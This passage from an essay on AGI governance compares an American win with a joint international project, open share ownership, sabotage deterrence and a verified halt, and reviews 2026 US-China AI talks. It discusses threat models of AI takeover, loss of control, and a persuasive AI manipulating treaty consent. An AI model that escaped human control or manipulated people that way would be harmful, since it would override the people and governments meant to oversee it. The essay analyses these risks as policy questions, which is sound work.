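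People outside the United States could have a say without having a vote. Countries could agree in advance on what the leader in AGI may not do in an emergency, and outsiders could have a right to be told about dangerous tests or to complain to an independent court. A more ambitious option is to create bodies in which they would vote. Critics say that giving outsiders a say could not work, because eight billion people cannot vote on a training run, and if governments voted for them, Xi Jinping would speak for 1.4 billion people who never elected him. Bostrom and colleagues add that superintelligence may require worldwide decisions much faster than countries usually agree on treaties. These are good objections to a world referendum, but the more limited options don't require one.

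Poor countries will struggle to use even a modest say. In December 2024, Abungu and colleagues knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated how people used AI in its country. They think governments would have trouble blocking harmful foreign systems, because people could get around a block with software that hides their location. They advise these governments to set up expert groups on highly capable AI and to form coalitions that put pressure on AI companies and rich countries while the technology is still in development. Kenya has little to bargain with alone, but it would have more if it acted with India, Brazil and the rest of Africa, whose people are a large part of the market that American and Chinese companies both want.

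Some philosophers reject the demand for a say. Richard Arneson argues that nobody has a basic right to political power and people should arrange power in whatever way produces the best results. On this view, if American control gave everyone longer and happier lives than any alternative, a Kenyan would have no valid complaint about lacking a vote.

People have defended empires this way before. John Stuart Mill, who supported representative government in Britain, worked for the East India Company for 35 years. He thought despotism was a legitimate way to govern peoples he called barbarians, as long as it improved them. In 1943, two to three million people died in a famine in British-ruled Bengal. Britain had an elected parliament and a lively press, but Bengalis could not vote the British government out. India has had no famine on that scale since independence, and the economist Amartya Sen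 gives much of the credit to elections and newspapers.

Arneson could accept all of this, because it is an argument from results that people usually do better when they have some power over those who govern them. He might add that superintelligence could break the pattern. Bostrom and colleagues list three reasons to let people take part in decisions: they know things that officials don't, their interests are more likely to count, and taking part may be valuable in itself. A superintelligence might know more than all of them and predict what each would want, which would weaken the first two reasons. But its owners would still have to tell it to care about Bengal or Kenya, and people there would need some way to find out whether it did.

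Consent would become less reliable too. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. If Kenya signed a treaty accepting American leadership after negotiating with such a system, its signature would be little evidence of real consent. They suggest treating consent as valid only if the weaker side had a good AI adviser of its own, but Kenya's adviser might well be an American model running in an American data centre.

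### What the world thinks of the two countries

Recent polls make it hard to claim that the rest of the world wants America to lead. *China Edges Past U.S. in Global Approval Ratings* (Ray, Vigers and Ritter, 2026) describes Gallup surveys from more than 130 countries in 2025. In the median country, 36% approved of China's leadership and 31% of America's, down from 39% a year earlier. Disapproval of American leadership reached a record 48%. Approval fell most steeply among allies. In NATO countries it dropped 14 points to 21%, according to Gallup's *US Leadership Approval* page.

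China's lead in approval ratings does not mean that people want China in charge. In 45% of countries, more people disapproved than approved of both governments. Germany, which is not close to building AGI, got the highest rating, 48%. The median also weights Kosovo and India equally, although India has about 800 times as many people.

India is one of only six countries out of 36 where people see America more favorably than China, according to Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (2026). Pew interviewed 42,151 adults between February and May 2026. Most of the interviews probably took place after war broke out with Iran in late February, and the war may have lowered America's ratings.

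Pew's more detailed questions are more useful. Overall, more people said that the American government respects its own people's freedoms than said so of China's, though the gap has shrunk. In Sweden, the share who said the American government does so fell from 61% in 2021 to 27%. But in 17 middle-income countries, a median of 75% said that America interferes in other countries' affairs a great deal or a fair amount, compared with 45% for China. South Africans were more likely to call China a reliable partner than to say so of America, by 72% to 46%, while Filipinos were more likely to say so of America, by 81% to 42%. People abroad seem to judge how a government treats its own citizens separately from how it treats other countries, and their answers depend a lot on where they live.

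These answers are some evidence of how each country has treated outsiders, who know things about it that its own citizens may not. But they are poor evidence of consent. Neither poll asked who should control AGI, and people can approve of a powerful country's government and still want to be able to refuse its orders. Opinions also change. The share of Canadians with a favorable view of the United States fell from 57% in 2023 to 33% in 2026. If Canada had given the United States lasting control over its affairs in 2023, Canadians could not have taken it back when they changed their minds.

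## Outcomes in which no single country wins

Someone who wants neither America nor China to have lasting power over her country has reason to ask whether any country has to win. Several countries could build AGI together. Investors around the world could own the company that builds it. Governments could threaten to sabotage any project that got too far ahead, or they could all agree to stop developing AGI.

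How much she should want an American victory depends on how good these outcomes would be and whether any of them could really happen. She would want to know how likely it is that people would lose control of the AI, or that someone would use it to become a tyrant. She would also ask who would share the benefits and whether people like her would have a say.

### A joint project

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill drafts a treaty for a joint project with nine founding countries. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply things that chipmakers need. The founders would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. Other countries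 could buy in later.

Votes would depend on shares, which MacAskill would divide like this:

| Shareholder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries that follow the rules | 10% |
| Countries and companies that buy in later | 23% |

America could decide most things alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The second condition may turn out to be the important one, because companies would get no votes. If they bought all of the last 23%, America would hold just over two-thirds of the remaining votes, and only the other founders could block a major decision it wanted.

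The founders would also have physical ways to stop it. Half of the data centres would be outside America, and the leaders of every founding country would have a switch that could shut them all down. If technically possible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and nobody could decrypt it unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These are good safeguards against theft, but they are weaker against a president who sends soldiers into a data centre where the AI is already running.

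MacAskill's model for this is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which he wrote with Rose Hadshar, explains that America could have built the network alone in the 1960s but chose partners to win friends in poor countries during the Cold War. America began with 60.1% of the votes, and important decisions needed its votes plus another 12.5%. For some of these decisions, the extra share fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them.

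The satellite network reached every continent by 1969. Its members then renegotiated, as originally agreed, and capped America's share of the vote at 40% from 1973. America had peacefully given up some control despite its large technological lead. But a satellite network cannot be used to disarm the other members, as a superintelligence might be. MacAskill's treaty would also be temporary, with a new agreement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. By then, America might have a superintelligence and see no reason to accept a 40% cap.

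America might join to share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Its allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or sell them to China. MacAskill admits that many such threats seem unlikely now, but he thinks governments would behave very differently if they believed AGI was close.

A joint project might be better than an American one at keeping AI under control, because pooling chips and researchers would produce a longer lead. MacAskill thinks that being able to pause for even a few months during an intelligence explosion could be hugely valuable. But to get that lead, he would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt, so AGI would arrive sooner. Approving a policy on when to slow down would require two-thirds of the votes. A pause the policy did not require seems to be an ordinary decision,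 which America could block alone.

The project would make tyranny less likely, since an American president who suspended elections would still have to deal with the other founding countries. It would do less for people outside those countries. If Kenya followed the rules without investing, it would get about 0.06% of the shares. If annual profits were $5 trillion, the figure in the windfall clause example, Kenya would receive about $3 billion, or a little over $50 for each Kenyan. Kenya could also buy access to approved models, and members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. But only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board. The founders, with about 9% of the world's people, would hold 67% of the shares. MacAskill calls this unjust, but suspects it is the only feasible way to get any international control.

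### Shares in a company

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes something closer to what exists now. One or more companies would build AGI under rules set by a government, probably the American one, and people and governments everywhere could buy shares. He would strengthen the companies' governance and make it harder for a government to seize them. In a preamble to a later version, he describes the model as "basically the status quo", then qualifies this by saying that the status quo imperfectly resembles it. He does not have great confidence in the model, but wants people to be able to compare it with the alternatives.

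The main attraction of open global investment is that it requires no new institution. *open global investment comparisons and critique* summarises Bostrom's argument that property rights are well tested, whereas the rules of a new international body would not be. A Brazilian pension fund can already buy shares in Google's parent company and would profit if Google built AGI. Foreign ownership might also give the owners' governments a reason not to attack the data centres.

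But shares go to people who can afford them. If an AI company were worth $5 trillion, 1% of it would cost $50 billion, more than a third of what Kenya produces in a year. A charity could buy shares for poor countries if donors gave it the money.

Owning shares also brings little power. Google's founders hold about half of the votes in its parent company through special shares, so other investors cannot outvote them. Investors could also do little if the US government took over the company or froze foreigners' shares. In 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves. They had good reason, since Russia had just invaded Ukraine, but the Chinese government would surely consider that precedent before investing heavily in an American AI company.

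Open ownership would therefore spread money more widely than power. Its effect on safety would depend almost entirely on the government's rules, because shareholders in competing companies usually want their own company to hurry.

### Peace through the threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang oppose an American Manhattan Project for AGI, even though Schmidt had led the commission that called for much more military spending on AI, and Wang had just bought the advertisement about winning "the AI War". Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect China to attack an American project that might let America dominate it, and they expect America to do the same to a Chinese one. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

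A country could begin by spying on its rival's project and secretly interfering with training runs. If that failed, it could attack the power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this threat already exists. They want governments to make the situation more stable by saying clearly what would provoke an attack, and by building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

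The idea requires very little trust. If the threat worked, no country could get a decisive strategic advantage, and neither power would dominate Kenya. The threat might also restrain a project that seemed likely to lose control of its AI, since losing control would endanger its rivals too.

Progress towards superintelligence is much harder to see than a missile launch. A company that discovered a better algorithm could improve its AI enormously while using the same chips in the same building. A rival government might wait too long for proof, or start a war over a mistaken suspicion. Better AI would also help its owner defend against sabotage, so threatening sabotage could be least effective when it was most needed.

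Wang now seems more worried about control. On 22 November 2026, as Meta's chief AI officer, he wrote that it was hard to imagine people staying in control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Sabotage could delay such a system but would not give anyone a way to control it.

The balance would also not protect people from oppression by their own governments. A dictator could keep his AI just below the level that would provoke an attack and still use it to watch his citizens. Only countries capable of sabotage would have any influence, so Kenyans, for example, would have no more say than they had over American and Soviet missiles. A cyberattack on a data centre might also shut down hospital systems that ran there.

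### An agreed halt

A halt would need a limit that inspectors could check, and the usual suggestion is to limit the computing used to train a model. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, members could not use more than 10²⁷ operations without permission, and they would have to accept oversight to make sure the model was not learning to automate AI research. Under a halt, nobody would get permission until researchers could show that going further was safe. A slowdown would let the limit rise a little each year.

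Countries could check for large AI projects, which need so many chips and so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips and examine how they were being used, and governments could reward engineers who reported secret projects.

Cheating could still succeed. Suppose inspectors and spies had a 10% chance each month of discovering a secret project. The chance that it would stay hidden for n months would be

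P(hidden) = (1 − 0.1)ⁿ

A project that needed 24 months would have an 8% chance of finishing undetected. If better algorithms cut the time to six months, its chance would rise to 53%. A halt that limited only computing power would therefore become easier to break every year, unless governments kept lowering the limit or also restricted research into algorithms. MacAskill's treaty allows the limit to change for this reason.

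Past treaties show how much inspection matters. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons that provided for no inspections, then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop such weapons. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a scientist defected in 1989. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's bases, and the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. A large data centre is easier to find than a germ laboratory, but an AI project that needed only a few thousand chips might not be.

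A halt that held would reduce the risk of losing control more than any of the other proposals. It would also keep AGI away from dictators, though they could still use the AI they already had. But the farmer in western Kenya would wait longer for her malaria vaccine, and some people who might have lived would die because of the delay. Her government would keep whatever power it has now, but it might get no vote on when the halt ended.

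Compared with an American victory that let Washington dominate the world, the proposals might look like this to an outsider:

| | Losing control | Tyranny | Benefits | Say for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint project | Less likely if members use their lead to slow down | Less likely | Wider, and partly guaranteed | Some for members, little for others |
| Open ownership | About as likely | Slightly less likely | Wider among people who can afford shares | Little |
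| Threat of sabotage | Hard to tell | Less likely worldwide, but not within countries | Hard to tell | None for weak countries |
| Agreed halt | Much less likely while it lasts | Less likely | Later for everyone | Depends on who writes the treaty |

An outsider who thinks there is even a 10% chance of an AI takeover should probably rank a verified halt first. One confident that alignment will succeed might prefer the joint project, because it would bring the medicines sooner.

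### Fears about a world authority

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant preferred a voluntary federation of free countries to a world state as a way to secure lasting peace. He argued that laws lose their force as a government grows larger, and that a state that absorbed all the others would become a soulless despotism and eventually collapse into anarchy.

AI could make the outcome Kant feared worse. He expected the despotism to collapse because it could not govern such a large area. But a government with millions of obedient AI systems might have no such difficulty, so people could be stuck under a despotism that never collapses.

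A body whose only job was to enforce a halt in AI development would not be a world state. International inspectors have visited nuclear reactors for decades without collecting taxes or commanding an army. This defence of a halt works well, at least while dangerous AI needs huge data centres. If anyone could build it at home with a few chips, inspectors would have to monitor private homes as well as data centres.

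It works less well for a joint project. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could turn into a world government without anyone planning it. The project's board would decide what the AI obeyed. If the AI then became a superintelligence, the board could build an army, disarm other countries and prevent anyone else from catching up. A treaty might limit the board to research, but the board would have the power to ignore it. Forethought sees this as a reason to make the project multilateral and temporary, and to give the countries outside it large benefits and promises they can believe.

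Another objection is that sharing control could give some of it to dictators. A project run by the United Nations could give China and Russia a veto through the Security Council. Forethought proposes that democracies govern the project instead. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of being governed by the military or by a strong leader, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. It also argues that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from avoiding a single ruler. Representing 100 million people instead of one is a 100-million-fold increase, while expanding from there to the whole world is only about an 80-fold increase.

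That may be right about the range of opinions, but a Kenyan might want a vote so she can protect Kenya. Having 100 million foreigners with varied opinions in charge would not protect Kenya for her.

If China were left out, it could carry on alone and the race would continue. MacAskill would let it buy shares. Even if it bought all 23%, it would not have the third of the votes needed to block a major decision by itself, which should reassure Americans. But it is hard to see why Xi would agree to give up China's own projects and become a minority owner of one that America dominated.

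MacAskill suggests leaving Taiwan off the list of founders as an inducement to China. Taiwan makes most of the world's best chips, so it has a stronger claim to a place than New Zealand. It could still apply to join later, under the name Chinese Taipei. The omission may well be necessary, but 23 million people would lose a founder's vote because China, a more powerful country, objects to treating Taiwan as a country.

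Great powers have often settled their disputes at the expense of people excluded from the negotiations. In Berlin in 1884 and 1885, they agreed on rules for claiming African territory without inviting any Africans. The following year, Britain and Germany drew a line across East Africa, most of which is still the border between Kenya and Tanzania. America and China could similarly agree to share superintelligence and to stop everyone else from building it. This might prevent a war and be much safer than a race, but it could also leave Kenyans subject to two foreign powers instead of one.

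The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a milder example. Since 1970, it has let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while the other members promise not to build any. In return, the five agreed to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate towards disarmament, though they have done more to keep the first promise than the second. Still, nearly every country has joined, because a world with 40 nuclear powers would be worse. Weaker countries might accept an unequal AI treaty for the same reason, and they would be wise to insist on a date for renegotiating it.

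### What governments have agreed

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), this was the first time China had said so. Donald Trump and Xi had "constructive exchanges" about AI in Beijing in May 2026, and the two governments then planned a formal dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post (2026).

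The first session took place that September during trade talks in New York. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. One advantage of using trade negotiators is that they meet regularly. They can also more easily exchange a promise about AI safety for lower tariffs or more chips, and no other country is there to object.

After Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments published nearly identical texts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. They announce a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, another exchange in or by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), the White House added that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of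 "AI", but the Chinese text used "AI".

Neither text limits what anyone may build. The channel would be useful if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers and Beijing mistook it for an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo explains that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to tell each other about. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the relationship may not allow much more than such limited results at present.

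The next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, led to a bigger announcement with less evidence to support it. Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. China's account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention an agreement about military AI.

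The two accounts are compatible, since leaders can agree on things that China's state media choose not to report. But a promise that only one side has described is easy to deny later. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would also have to decide what counts as a major operation and how much a human must do, since an officer who approves 500 targets an hour is involved in each decision but has only about seven seconds to make it.

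*Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump also announced "joint guardrails", without saying what they were, and repeated at the same press conference that "whoever wins SI wins". He said he would accept reasonable regulations but not ones that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". In Shenzhen, he had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chinese and American officials scheduled the next round of their dialogue for 27 November.

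| | In writing | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Yes, in a text from each government | Which incidents count and who must report them |
| Humans involved in major military decisions (November 2026) | No | What counts as major, and how to check |
| "Joint guardrails" (November 2026) | No | What they are |
| Britain's Manchester Compact | Only as a proposal | The terms, and who will sign |

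China has also sought support from other countries. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 says that every country has an equal right to develop AI, whatever its size or political system, and opposes using technology monopolies to hold other countries back. In 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, likely to be based in Shanghai. According to Asia Times (2026), China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at the Shanghai conference in July 2026.

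A Kenyan official could reasonably find this more attractive than an American export package. China has an obvious motive, since it has fewer chips and would gain from rules against withholding them. The initiative also stresses national sovereignty. An organisation built on it would be unlikely to object if a member used AI to silence its critics, so ordinary Kenyans might have no say even if their government did.

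Britain's plan is more about safety. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which he wants the G20, a group of large economies, to sign at its summit in November 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. None of these aims would stop a country from building a superintelligence, although the first would be very hard to meet if a country did.

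Burnham was responding to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. The letter warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He admitted that the world could not wait a year for the summit. The institute plans to publish draft standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

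The compact will need American support to have much effect, and the G20 works by consensus. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports Trump's remark in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Trump is due to be in office until well after the summit. The American government's AI testing centre gets about $10 million a year, an eighth of what Britain's institute gets. Kenya has no seat of its own at the G20, but the African Union joined in 2023, so Kenyans will have some representation in Manchester, which they lack in meetings between Bessent and He.
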